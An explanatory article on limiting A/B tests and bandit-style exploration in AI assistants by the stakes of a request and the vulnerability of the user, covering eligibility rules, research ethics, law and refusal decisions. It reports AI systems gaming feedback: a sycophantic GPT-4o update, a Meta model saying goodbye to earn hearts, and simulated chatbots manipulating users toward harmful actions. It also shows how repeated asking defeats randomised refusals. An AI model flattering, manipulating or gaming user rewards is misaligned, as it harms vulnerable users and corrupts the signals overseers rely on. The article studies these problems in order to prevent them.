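# Restricting exploration by the stakes of a request and the vulnerability of the user in AI assistants

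## What does it mean for an assistant to explore, and how can exploration be restricted?

In machine learning, exploration means choosing an option that a system does not currently estimate to be best, in order to learn how well it performs. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini explores when it gives some users an answer, a tone or a whole model version before its developer knows how well it works. The developer learns from every trial, but the user may get a worse response than usual, and occasionally a harmful one.

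A developer can limit that risk by restricting where the trials take place. An assistant might try unproven responses to requests for recipes and birthday poems, while a system that the developer has already tested always handles medical, legal and crisis conversations, conversations with minors, and decisions about whether to refuse a request. Stating such a restriction exactly requires a few formal concepts, mostly from the theory of bandit problems.

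### Learning from one response at a time

A contextual bandit is a learning problem that runs in rounds. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes it for search engines, and the description applies to chatbots with little change. In each round, the system observes a context x, picks an action a, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It picks actions according to its policy, π, where π(a|x) is the probability of action a in context x. The system sees only the reward of the action it chose, which is also true in *OLIVIA* (2026), where the same model is applied to agents built on language models.

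Suppose a chatbot is often asked how to remove red wine from a wool jumper. The context is the question plus whatever the system has on record about the user and the conversation so far. Response A is a list of steps, and response B first asks whether the label allows washing. A thumbs-up counts as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0. A has earned a thumbs-up in 70% of several thousand conversations, and B in 6 of its first 10. A system that always picks the response with the higher average will choose A every time from now on. Even if B would actually please 80% of users, the system will never correct its low estimate of B, because it only collects further rewards for A.

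The remedy is to give B occasionally, for example with probability 0.02, and A the rest of the time. Over the next 10,000 such questions, about 200 users get B. If 160 of them give a thumbs-up, the developer learns that B satisfies about 80% of users. If B had satisfied only 40%, about 60 fewer users would have been satisfied than if all 200 had received A.

The figure 0.02 is the propensity of response B, the probability with which the system chose the response that it logged. Developers need to store it, because it lets them correct for how rarely they tried something. To estimate what would happen if everyone got B, divide each reward that B earned by its propensity, add up, and divide by the number of rounds: 160 / 0.02 = 8,000, and 8,000 / 10,000 = 0.8. Jagerman and colleagues write the general form, for any policy π and a log of t rounds, as

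R(π) = (1/t) Σ (rᵢ / pᵢ) · π(aᵢ|xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the propensity in round i. They also note its weakness, which is that small propensities make the estimate very noisy. At a propensity of zero there is nothing to divide, since the log holds no case of B at all (a condition known as deficient support).

A developer can avoid exploration by learning only from logs of the existing system, so that no user receives an untried response. However, as Jagerman and colleagues point out, good options that the existing system never picks then stay undiscovered. A bandit also simplifies a chat by treating each round as separate, whereas a bad reply to a distressed person changes what that person writes next, or whether they write again.

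### The forms exploration takes in assistants

Developers of assistants rarely use the word "exploration" for their experiments on users. They call them A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a model or of its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message). In bandit terms, the version is the action and each group's share of users is the propensity. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. After a candidate model passes the safety checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, such a test gave favourable results for an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after its launch because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled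 their anger.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe one such test in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a model for Meta's assistant, Meta AI, that differed only in how strongly training rewarded replies likely to earn a heart emoji. They then assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each. The most strongly optimised version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline but scored about 16% lower on helpfulness in offline evaluation. It had also learned to say goodbye as a way of earning hearts. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, against 0.72% for the baseline, sometimes turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. The gain in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The unproven behaviour therefore made the most difference in emotional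 conversations, which are among the most likely to involve a user in distress.

In a side-by-side comparison, by contrast, the assistant shows two responses to the same prompt and asks which one the user prefers. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workbench for developers, says that users may occasionally see such a pair and that Google records both responses and the choice. The user at least knows that something is being tested and can fall back on the other answer. This helps when the request is for a poem, but much less when the user can't tell which of two dosages is right. Some users also don't want to be testers. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes ChatGPT's notice "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT" and objects to unpaid testing.

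In the textbook form of exploration, an algorithm chooses among candidate responses and sometimes deliberately picks one other than the one it currently rates highest. Microsoft's *Use cases for Personalizer* defines exploration this way. Personalizer was a cloud service that chose which content an app should show, and Microsoft scheduled it to retire on 1 October 2026. The online tutoring system in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) is closer to an assistant. It learned from data on a million students which hint or explanation to give after a wrong answer, and learning outcomes improved significantly. Tailoring the hint to the individual student added little over finding the best hint for everyone.

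A language model draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question asked twice usually gets two different answers. This sampling variation counts as exploration only if someone compares the outcomes in order to improve the system.

Exploration can be hard to separate from normal operation, however. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a code-completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from how programmers respond to its partly random suggestions. In a simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model suggests nothing. Training then makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Rolling out each new version and collecting data from it takes up to two hours. Cursor later extended the method to its coding agent, Composer.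 *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after automated checks for regressions. Both are the company's own accounts. Such a system has no separate experiment to switch off, because every new version is itself largely untried. Protecting some requests would mean answering them with an older, tested version.

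### Stakes and vulnerability

The stakes of a request are how large and how irreversible the harm from a bad response could be. Size and irreversibility can vary separately. Code that breaks a build may take a team an afternoon to fix, but a command that deletes the only copy of a family's photographs cannot be undone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an interaction as high-stakes when the context indicates that the model's output could lead to substantial real-world consequences, and gives investment and medical advice as examples.

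A user is vulnerable if a given bad response would harm them more than it would harm most people, for instance because of age, illness or crisis. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) similarly defines an unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model, o3, rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. It rated every answer once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by someone who reported professional experience in the field. Adding the profile lowered the rating from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for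 highly vulnerable users, while for users with low vulnerability the rating stayed at 5 or rose slightly. Since the questions and answers were the same both times, the drop comes from the user profile alone. Its true size is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts.

Two cases show why a restriction should consider both the stakes of the request and the vulnerability of the user. In the first, a child asks for help with fractions ten minutes after writing that she does not want to be alive. The stakes of the request are very low, but a curt or oddly cheerful reply could do her real harm. In the second, an accountant asks about the tax treatment of a client's property sale. A wrong answer could be expensive, but the accountant knows the field and will probably check. An assistant that restricts exploration only by stakes would experiment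 on the child but not the accountant, and one that restricts it only by vulnerability would do the reverse.

The stakes of a request and the vulnerability of the user also interact. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) separates two elements in its test profiles: risk domains, which determine the type and severity of harm, and user-specific factors, which shape how a person takes in and acts on information. It stresses that the risk depends on the combination. For example, a user's old age matters much more when they ask about mixing medicines than when they ask about a crossword clue.

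### The eligibility rule

With these terms the restriction fits on one line. Let e(x) be the exploration rate, the probability that a request with context x gets an exploratory response. Then

e(x) = e₀ if x is eligible, and e(x) = 0 otherwise.

The eligibility rule decides which contexts count as eligible. A strict one requires low stakes, a user who is not vulnerable, and a request that raises no question of refusal. Everything else stays on the baseline policy, π_b, the tested policy that answers whenever exploration is not allowed. If q stands for the policy on trial, the assistant as a whole follows

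π(a|x) = (1 − e(x)) · π_b(a|x) + e(x) · q(a|x).

For an excluded conversation, the second term is zero and the baseline always answers. Its answers may still vary, because π_b can itself be random, and they may still be bad. Jagerman and colleagues assume that the baseline's actions are always safe to execute, which is reasonable for a search engine but less so for a chatbot.

If an assistant receives a million requests, of which 50,000 (5%) are high-stakes, and e₀ is 2%, then with no restriction 20,000 requests get an exploratory response, including 1,000 high-stakes ones. A perfect eligibility rule, one that never misjudges a request, reduces the 1,000 to zero and leaves 19,000 trials. Raising e₀ to about 2.1% would restore the original total, but the developer would still learn nothing about how the new responses do on the 50,000 high-stakes requests. The 1,000 is the number of people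 exposed to an untried response, not the number harmed, since many of those responses will be as good as the baseline's, or better.

A graded rule lowers the exploration rate as risk rises instead of cutting it to zero. The simplest version is e(x) = e₀ · (1 − s(x)), where s(x) is a risk score between 0 and 1, though deployed systems might use more elaborate algorithms. If every high-stakes request in the example scores 0.9, the exploration rate for those requests is 0.2%, and 100 of the 50,000 get an exploratory response. The developer still gets some evidence about high-stakes requests, but not much, because each of those 100 records enters the estimate with a weight of 1 / 0.002 = 500. The rule also still includes 100 people with serious questions in a trial. The choice between the two rules depends largely on whether it is acceptable to include any such people.

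A developer can also restrict which responses an assistant may try, without restricting the contexts in which it explores. Microsoft advised customers of Personalizer to think carefully before applying it to choices that are "consequential or irreversible", which resembles an eligibility rule. For anonymous or underage users, though, it advised removing inappropriate films from the list of candidates, so that exploration could continue among the rest.

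The effect of an eligibility rule depends on what x contains and how often the assistant evaluates the rule. The child with the fractions is eligible if x is only the latest message, but not if x is the whole conversation. A/B tests complicate this because they usually assign a person to a version before anyone knows what that person will ask. Han and colleagues randomised users in this way. To apply an eligibility rule in such a test, the assistant would have to move a user back to the baseline partway through a conversation, and the developer could then compare the versions only on the messages that remained eligible.

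### Experiments, routing and training data

An eligibility rule determines who may be experimented on. Assistants already have rules about which model answers and whose conversations are used for training, and either is easy to mistake for a limit on experiments.

ChatGPT's safety router is a rule about which model answers. In 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. By October of that year, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described the router as in use. Those conversations could still be part of experiments, because a developer can run an A/B test between two versions of the reasoning model. The router itself began as a trial. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced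 by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had "started testing" it, and that it switched models message by message and only temporarily. OpenAI was trying out a new way of responding on exactly the sensitive conversations that an eligibility rule would exclude. It may have had good reason to, since a better response to distress eventually has to be tried with distressed people.

Training rules govern what happens to a conversation afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a setting that lets parents opt out of having a teenager's conversations used to improve the models. As OpenAI describes it, the setting doesn't affect which version of the model the teenager talks to. Google leaves part of the selection to users by asking them not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive or personal information. Keeping a conversation on the baseline model doesn't by itself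 keep it out of training, either. A user can give a thumbs-down to a medical conversation held entirely on the baseline, and that rating can feed the reward for the next model unless a separate rule excludes it.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned, in some cases, to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. This phase would include only people who consent to the experiment, but they may still ask the alpha version high-stakes questions, such as one about chest pain.

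## Why exclude medical, legal and crisis conversations and minors?

Researchers were concerned about who bears the risk of automated experiments several years before ChatGPT. The announcement for the *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) described how engineers at online services often ran tests on hundreds of thousands of people, using software to vary what each person saw. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) discussed systems that run such experiments autonomously, such as contextual bandits. They applied principles from medical research ethics, namely protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them and distributing that risk fairly. They considered the matter urgent because it affected critical infrastructure such as transport and healthcare, but they presented it as a set of open questions.

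A fair distribution of risk is hard to arrange when different groups share one learning system. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) compares a minority's regret when a standard bandit algorithm, LinUCB, serves only the minority with its regret when the algorithm also serves the majority. A group's regret is the reward its members would have received from the best available choices minus the reward they actually received. In one constructed example, inspired by driving directions, the minority's regret stays below a fixed number when the algorithm serves only the minority. When the majority is present, that regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of users (for a million users, √T is 1,000). In a slight variation of the example, the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues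 proved that no algorithm can secure the better of the two outcomes in every case.

So exploring only on the majority doesn't by itself protect everyone else, because what the system learns from the majority changes how it treats the rest. An eligibility rule prevents this only while excluded conversations stay on a baseline that doesn't learn from the trials. Raghavan and colleagues also found that if users' situations vary enough, an algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly vanishes. In that case, the system doesn't need to run deliberate trials on anyone.

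In its guidance for Personalizer, its commercial bandit service, Microsoft told developers to consider when exploration might cause harm. It warned about irreversible choices and underage users, and advised against using the service to rank specific loan, financial or insurance products. Two of its reasons for that advice also apply to a chatbot's medical and legal answers. People may be unable to see or dispute the data behind a choice, and it can take years, and information "beyond the click", to know whether a recommendation was good.

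The guidance did not rule out whole subjects, however. It listed choosing which wellness tip to send as a typical use. It also warned that recommending school courses without enough exploration might propagate biases and keep users unaware of other options. In separate advice on performance, Microsoft suggested that some applications start with an exploration rate of 30% and reduce it to 10%, which may be fine for news articles but hardly for questions about chest pain.

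### Proposals for language-model assistants

No published work seems to propose the full restriction, which would keep medical, legal and crisis conversations and all minors on the baseline policy. Several works propose parts of it, usually in their ethics sections.

The closest work on minors is *CR4T* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites unsafe answers and blunt refusals into safer, more constructive replies for adolescents. It reports only offline tests on benchmark-style prompts, with no live conversations with minors. *CR4T* argues that any deployment with minors would require child development experts, counsellors and other specialists, regulatory oversight, and approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines research on people before it starts. These requirements are stricter than an eligibility rule in that they apply to the first version a child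 sees as well as to later trials, but more permissive in that a trial that passes the review could go ahead.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) analyses past conversations from a commercial platform on which elderly parents make financial decisions under emotional pressure. It recommends formal ethics review before any A/B test there. The usual list of exclusions leaves out this group, and a rule based on topics could miss them because a sales conversation would probably not count as medical, legal or a crisis.

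A third proposal is to limit how the results are used. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) describes a bandit that recommends quiz questions. The paper says that the system should not use quiz outcomes for grading, discipline or high-stakes decisions, and that operators should monitor different groups of users separately and offer an opt-out where feasible. Separate monitoring is difficult when the groups are small. The paper's own main analysis covers 52 users in four groups, too few to support any claim about how a particular group fared.

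According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, clinicians and developers currently have no guidance on how to assess or mitigate the risks to people with severe mental illness when they deploy a language model.

### Severity, misleading rewards and consent

There are three reasons for an exclusion: a bad response can do severe or irreversible harm, the user's immediate reaction is a poor measure of the outcome, and the user has not consented to the trial or cannot.

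The simplest reason is the severity of the possible harm. The benefit of trying a new response is spread over many later users, while any harm falls on the person who received it. If asked, most people would probably accept that exchange when the harm is a spoiled dinner, but no improvement in later answers compensates a person who dies.

Unreliable feedback is a separate problem that can make exploration useless as well as risky. Suppose 1,000 people with a sore calf after a long flight ask an assistant what to do, and ten of them have a blood clot. If the assistant tells them to see a doctor the same day (response A), 60% give a thumbs-up. If it says they probably have a strained muscle (response B), 80% do, including eight of the ten with a clot, who don't yet know they have one. A bandit algorithm that learns from these ratings will come to favor B, and further trials will reinforce that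 choice.

Suppose all ten later changed their ratings to zero. B's average would fall from 0.80 to 0.792, and B would still win. Because rewards range from 0 to 1, a missed clot can't count as worse than a dull poem. For A to win, each missed clot would have to count for about −19 on a scale where a thumbs-up is 1. A developer could assign that value, but would first have to find out who had a clot, and the conversation log doesn't contain that information.

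Training on feedback can also produce problematic behaviour that averages across users hide. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), chatbots trained on simulated user feedback learned to encourage problematic behaviour in users who would reward it, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another simulation, the chatbot became more likely to steer users towards harmful actions, such as trying a drug, when those actions led to better feedback later in the conversation. Because the users were simulated, these results show that the effect is possible but not how common it is in real products.

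The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 suggests that this can happen in real products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises New York Times reporting, a version labelled "HH" internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The OpenAI team responsible for the model's tone had found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. People who are becoming dependent on a chatbot, or losing touch with reality through it, also come back more often.

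A better measure can reduce this problem. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised field study of a sales chatbot, treated honesty and customer welfare as outcomes on a par with revenue. Human auditors reviewed a random sample of each agent's conversations, plus every conversation that drew a visitor complaint or an automated alert, without knowing which agent they were reading. Auditors can check whether a claim about a product is false, but a diagnosis is harder to check because even a doctor reading the transcript can't examine the patient.

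Nearly all of these experiments lack users' consent, whatever the topic. In the same sales study, the website owners gave written consent to randomisation, while the visitors who talked to the chatbot were informed only through each site's privacy notice and consent banner. *Criterion Validity* states that agreeing to a platform's terms of service is not informed consent to research publication. If missing consent were enough to exclude a conversation, an assistant could hardly explore at all. It is a special reason for exclusion only where asking wouldn't solve the problem. A nine-year-old can click "I agree" without being able to weigh up the risk. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that severe mental illness can also impair a person's judgment and distort their thinking in ways that affect how they engage with a language model.

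### How well the grounds fit each category

The first two grounds apply strongly to some medical conversations. A wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill, and the patient may rate it highly before the harm occurs. But medical conversations also include questions like how to remove a plaster without pulling hairs. The harm from a bad answer there is trivial, and the user knows within a minute whether the advice worked. Most adults with a medical question can also give informed consent, so they could be asked for it.

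Medicine allows experiments on patients but restricts them. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) describes a conflict between exploration, which may require giving a treatment that turns out to be inferior, and a clinician's obligation to treat each patient as well as possible. It adds that a strict duty to take only the action currently believed to be best would slow learning, and that the resulting lack of information can itself be unfair. Clinical trials deal with this conflict through consent and prior review, but an A/B test inside a chatbot usually has neither the patient's consent nor an independent reviewer. The comparison therefore supports excluding medical conversations from ordinary product tests, but not from every possible trial.

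The strongest reason to exclude legal conversations is that user feedback on them is poor. Someone who asks whether to accept a settlement may be delighted with an answer that proves wrong in court two years later. The harm is often financial and sometimes recoverable, but a missed appeal deadline or an unwise statement to the police can be impossible to undo. Consent is a weak reason for exclusion, since most people with a legal question are competent adults. Excluding only requests that involve a deadline, a signature or a criminal charge would avoid much of the danger and still let an assistant experiment with how to explain what a trust is.

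All three grounds apply to crisis conversations. Stanford SPIRALS cites an estimate by OpenAI that more than a million users show suicidal intent each week when they talk with its chatbots. If an assistant explored on 2% of those users, about 20,000 suicidal people would receive an untried response each week. If one in a thousand of these responses were dangerously worse than the baseline's, 20 people a week would receive one. Someone in that state is also poorly placed to judge whether an answer helped or to consider an invitation to take part in research.

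Yet researchers do run experiments in mental health. *Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (2023) describes a system in which a bandit chooses supportive messages and learns from users' ratings. It argues that such experiments can benefit vulnerable people, because conventional programmes tend to suit the average participant. A team of social and behavioural scientists decided which messages the bandit could choose from. A chatbot lacks this safeguard because its language model writes a new message each time, so nobody can read all the candidates beforehand.

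Koko, an online emotional support service, was less careful. In *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023), the psychologist John Grohol criticised the company for using OpenAI's GPT-3 model with people who had come for mental health support. He argued that experiments on vulnerable groups must follow the ethics of research on human subjects, and that it wasn't clear Koko had done so. He objected to the missing consent and oversight, so his criticism would apply even if every reply had been helpful.

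The exclusion of **minors** differs from the others because it is defined by the person and covers every topic. Most of what a twelve-year-old asks an assistant, such as homework questions, carries low stakes, so severity can't justify a blanket exclusion. Feedback may mislead here too, since a pupil may well prefer the response that simply gives the answer. But a tutoring system can use test results as its reward, and the one that learned from a million students improved learning outcomes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026) also lists personalised learning among the ways tailored services can benefit young people.

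The case for excluding minors therefore rests mostly on consent, and a parent can give permission. The arguments for exclusion are weak when a parent has agreed, the stakes are low and the reward measures learning. They are much stronger for companion chatbots and emotional conversations, where a child's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the conversation is good for them.

### The untested baseline

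The argument so far assumes that the baseline is the safer choice. Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics and law, disputes the thinking behind that assumption. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) discusses an article she wrote with Christopher Chabris about a hypothetical chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their colleagues save. If the executive sends the letter to everyone, few people object, although she will never know whether it helped. If she sends it to a random half to find out, people feel that she has experimented on them. Meyer calls this difference in reaction the A/B illusion because in both cases a powerful person imposes an untested practice on others without their consent.

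She writes that if the people in an experiment are vulnerable, we should worry just as much about imposing an untested practice A on all of them as about comparing A with B. She notes that women and people with AIDS have demanded to be included in medical research because exclusion denied them the benefits of that research.

There is good evidence that chatbots' ordinary behaviour is unsafe for the people an exclusion is meant to protect. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that language models tended to respond appropriately to explicit statements of crisis but failed on indirect ones. When someone asked for factual information about a method of self-harm without mentioning distress, the models gave neutral or even instructional answers, without asking about the person's intentions or offering support. An exclusion that kept such a user on the baseline would have ensured that they received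 this kind of answer.

*MinorBench* (2025) found similar gaps for children. Even when the system prompt described the model as a chatbot for children, most models answered a very large number of questions about sexual topics and substances. Safety scores improved greatly only when the prompt gave the child's age as 12. Reasoning models did consistently worse than standard ones, so a newer baseline model isn't necessarily safer. Both works tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better on the same questions.

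Events at OpenAI in 2025 support the same conclusion. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, when Sam Altman and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The flattering update reached users a month later. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI withdrew that update, it went back to the March version.

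But the case for exclusion depends on a condition in Meyer's argument. She says flipping a coin between A and B is unobjectionable if it would be acceptable to give everyone A and also acceptable to give everyone B. Two versions of a letter about pensions meet that condition. For a person in crisis, nobody has established whether an untried response B would be acceptable. Meyer also restricts her claim to low-risk tests that aim to find out how a practice affects the people subject to it. A test of which reply to a lonely teenager produces more return visits would not meet that restriction. Ryan Calo, a legal scholar who responded to the article, objected that firms sometimes experiment simply to extract more money from their users.

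Defenders of exclusion can also reply that a developer can review a known baseline in advance. Clinicians can test a fixed model on hundreds of crisis messages, find the indirect questions it mishandles, and have the developer correct it before anyone in distress uses it. *MinorBench* achieved its improvement by adding a child's age to the prompt, without a live experiment on children. Reviewing every candidate that a fast-changing system tries is much harder, particularly if the system releases a new version every few hours.

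The strength of this reply depends on whether the review happens and what it covers. OpenAI tested its models on questions about suicide and health before the April 2025 launch. But the evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The update therefore was everyone's default model for a few days. An eligibility rule that defined the baseline as "whatever is currently in production" would have kept people in crisis on that model.

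Meyer supports prior review of experiments done without consent, but she warns that review boards sometimes approve unethical studies or block valuable ones. She thinks their main strength is that they include outsiders, since researchers are rarely disinterested judges of their own projects. She doubts that a company board with only insiders would offer the same protection.

Developers have good reason to keep unreviewed responses away from people in crisis or with urgent medical problems, because mistakes can do severe harm and feedback is poor. But the existing model may not be safe for these people either, so an exclusion is well founded only if the developer has checked that model on the same kinds of conversation, preferably with outside help, and checks it again after each update.

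### What the law requires

The US rules on research with human subjects include most of these ideas but apply to few of the companies that run chatbots. The main set, the Common Rule, covers research that a federal department or agency conducts or funds, so Meyer treats companies as generally exempt from it. The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a routine product test may not count as research, whoever funds it.

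Where the Common Rule does apply, a review board can waive informed consent for a study that poses only "minimal risk" if, among other conditions, researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver and the waiver would not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Minimal risk means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Comparing two birthday poems would clearly pose only minimal risk, but comparing two replies to a suicidal person probably would not. A company might argue otherwise, on the grounds that such people already talk to chatbots in daily life.

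A separate part of the federal regulations gives children additional protection. Researchers normally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Studies that pose more than minimal risk must meet further conditions, such as a prospect of direct benefit to the child. These provisions resemble the distinction drawn above between homework help and emotional conversations. But they too apply to a private company only when its research is federally funded or a partner institution applies them. The Food and Drug Administration's separate rules for clinical studies of drugs and medical devices do bind companies, but they matter little for an assistant that its developer doesn't offer as a medical device.

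*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and, increasingly, generative AI constantly experiment on people without the kind of institutional checks that medicine adopted after the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. For example, *Selling in the Wild* reports a company study that randomised real customers in 2026, and it does not claim to have had external ethics approval, study registration or independent statistical review.

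Article 60 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating live experiments themselves. As adopted in 2024, it lets providers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The provider must get the national authority's approval for a testing plan and informed consent from participants, though consent is not required for some law enforcement uses. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. The provider must appropriately protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and must ensure that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. That last condition closely matches the ground of irreversible harm.

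The article doesn't apply to assistants as such, though it would be a demanding eligibility rule if it did. It covers systems listed in an annex to the Act, which are high-risk because of their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or prioritising emergency calls. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't enter that list just because a user asks it about chest pain. The article also doesn't cover a new version of a product already on the market in the way it covers a test before launch.

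Disclosure rules apply to assistants more directly but require less. The agents in *Selling in the Wild* identified themselves as AI in their greeting, in line with a Californian law on bots and the AI Act's transparency obligations. Visitors therefore learned that they were talking to a machine, but they wouldn't have learned from the greeting alone that an experiment had assigned them to a particular agent.

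The rules on minors' data restrict experiments only indirectly. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires services directed at children under 13, and services that know they have such users, to obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting their personal information. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission amended the rule that implements the Act to require separate parental consent for most disclosures of a child's data to third parties, and explained that this includes disclosures for training AI. The Act does not cover teenagers. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent or guardian to consent to its use.

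Both laws affect what a bandit may record about a child, and therefore what its context x can contain. Neither prohibits a service from giving a child an untried response once it has the required consent to handle the data. A parent who agrees to data collection may not know that the service also runs experiments.

### What companies disclose

Companies have said more about training on sensitive conversations than about experimenting on them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions, in January 2026, it said it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. Like other training rules, this promise doesn't rule out A/B tests there. It also doesn't cover health questions people ask in an ordinary chat.

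Microsoft tells young users of its Copilot assistant that it monitors how Copilot performs, reviews user feedback and updates its systems regularly. A young person can infer that feedback influences later versions. They would need to know how Microsoft runs its trials to find out whether they might receive one of those versions before most other people.

No major laboratory appears to publish a list of conversations that it excludes from live experiments. Even when OpenAI described its A/B tests in unusual detail after the GPT-4o episode, it didn't name any topics or groups that it excludes from them. Laboratories may well have such rules internally, but without a published list, an outsider can't tell whether a suicidal teenager using an assistant could be part of an experiment.

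## Why exclude decisions about refusing a request?

Experimenting on medical, legal and crisis conversations is risky mainly because a bad response can hurt the person who asked. A bad decision about refusing can also hurt someone outside the conversation. If an assistant correctly tells a man how to track his former partner's phone, the answer satisfies him but puts her in danger. She can't rate the response, and she never agreed to the experiment. Asking users for consent would solve much of the problem with medical and legal questions, but it wouldn't protect her.

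OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that when the company detects a user planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may contact the police. This process doesn't rely on users' reactions, so it can find threats to third parties that a bandit learning from thumbs-up ratings has no information about.

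### What users reward

People tend to dislike refusals, including correct ones. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two responses. Refusals on ethical grounds cut the win rate from 36% to 8%, according to the summary in Kireyev's *RAW* (2026). The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those involving illegal content.

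In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants judged 3,840 request-response pairs. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%.

A thumbs-down is very weak evidence of whether a refusal was right. If the assistant refuses to help a man track his former partner, he will give it a thumbs-down, and so will a woman it refuses to help find a tracker on her own phone. A bandit algorithm that averages their ratings will learn to answer both requests.

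The same bias appears in reward models, which developers train to predict how good a response is and then use to train the assistant. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting users' heart reactions penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive a reward model can be to such feedback. They used follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations to infer how satisfied users were with about 186,000 responses. They used a language model to find and correct 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. With those corrections, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without them.

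However, the corrections also made the reward model worse on harmless requests, where it preferred the helpful answer in 72% of cases, down from 97%. Correcting about 0.3% of the labels was enough to move it from one kind of error towards the other. Users' ratings alone can't determine when an assistant should refuse, because someone must first judge whether each refusal was justified.

### Repeated attempts

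Randomising a refusal has a further problem, which is that people can ask again. Suppose an assistant should refuse a request but, in order to learn, answers it with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it refuses every one of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 2%, this probability is about 18% after 10 attempts, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. At an exploration rate that sounds cautious for recipes, a refusal would do little to stop someone willing to keep asking.

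In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations that Kireyev studied, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The set deliberately over-represented risky requests, so the figure describes the conversations in which a refusal matters most rather than those of ordinary users.

If an A/B test assigns each user to one version for its whole duration, a user's attempts are not independent, and a user in the stricter group is refused every time. But the formula still applies across people. If 50 people make the same request and each has a 2% chance of being in the permissive group, there is again a 64% chance that at least one gets an answer, and that person can pass it on.

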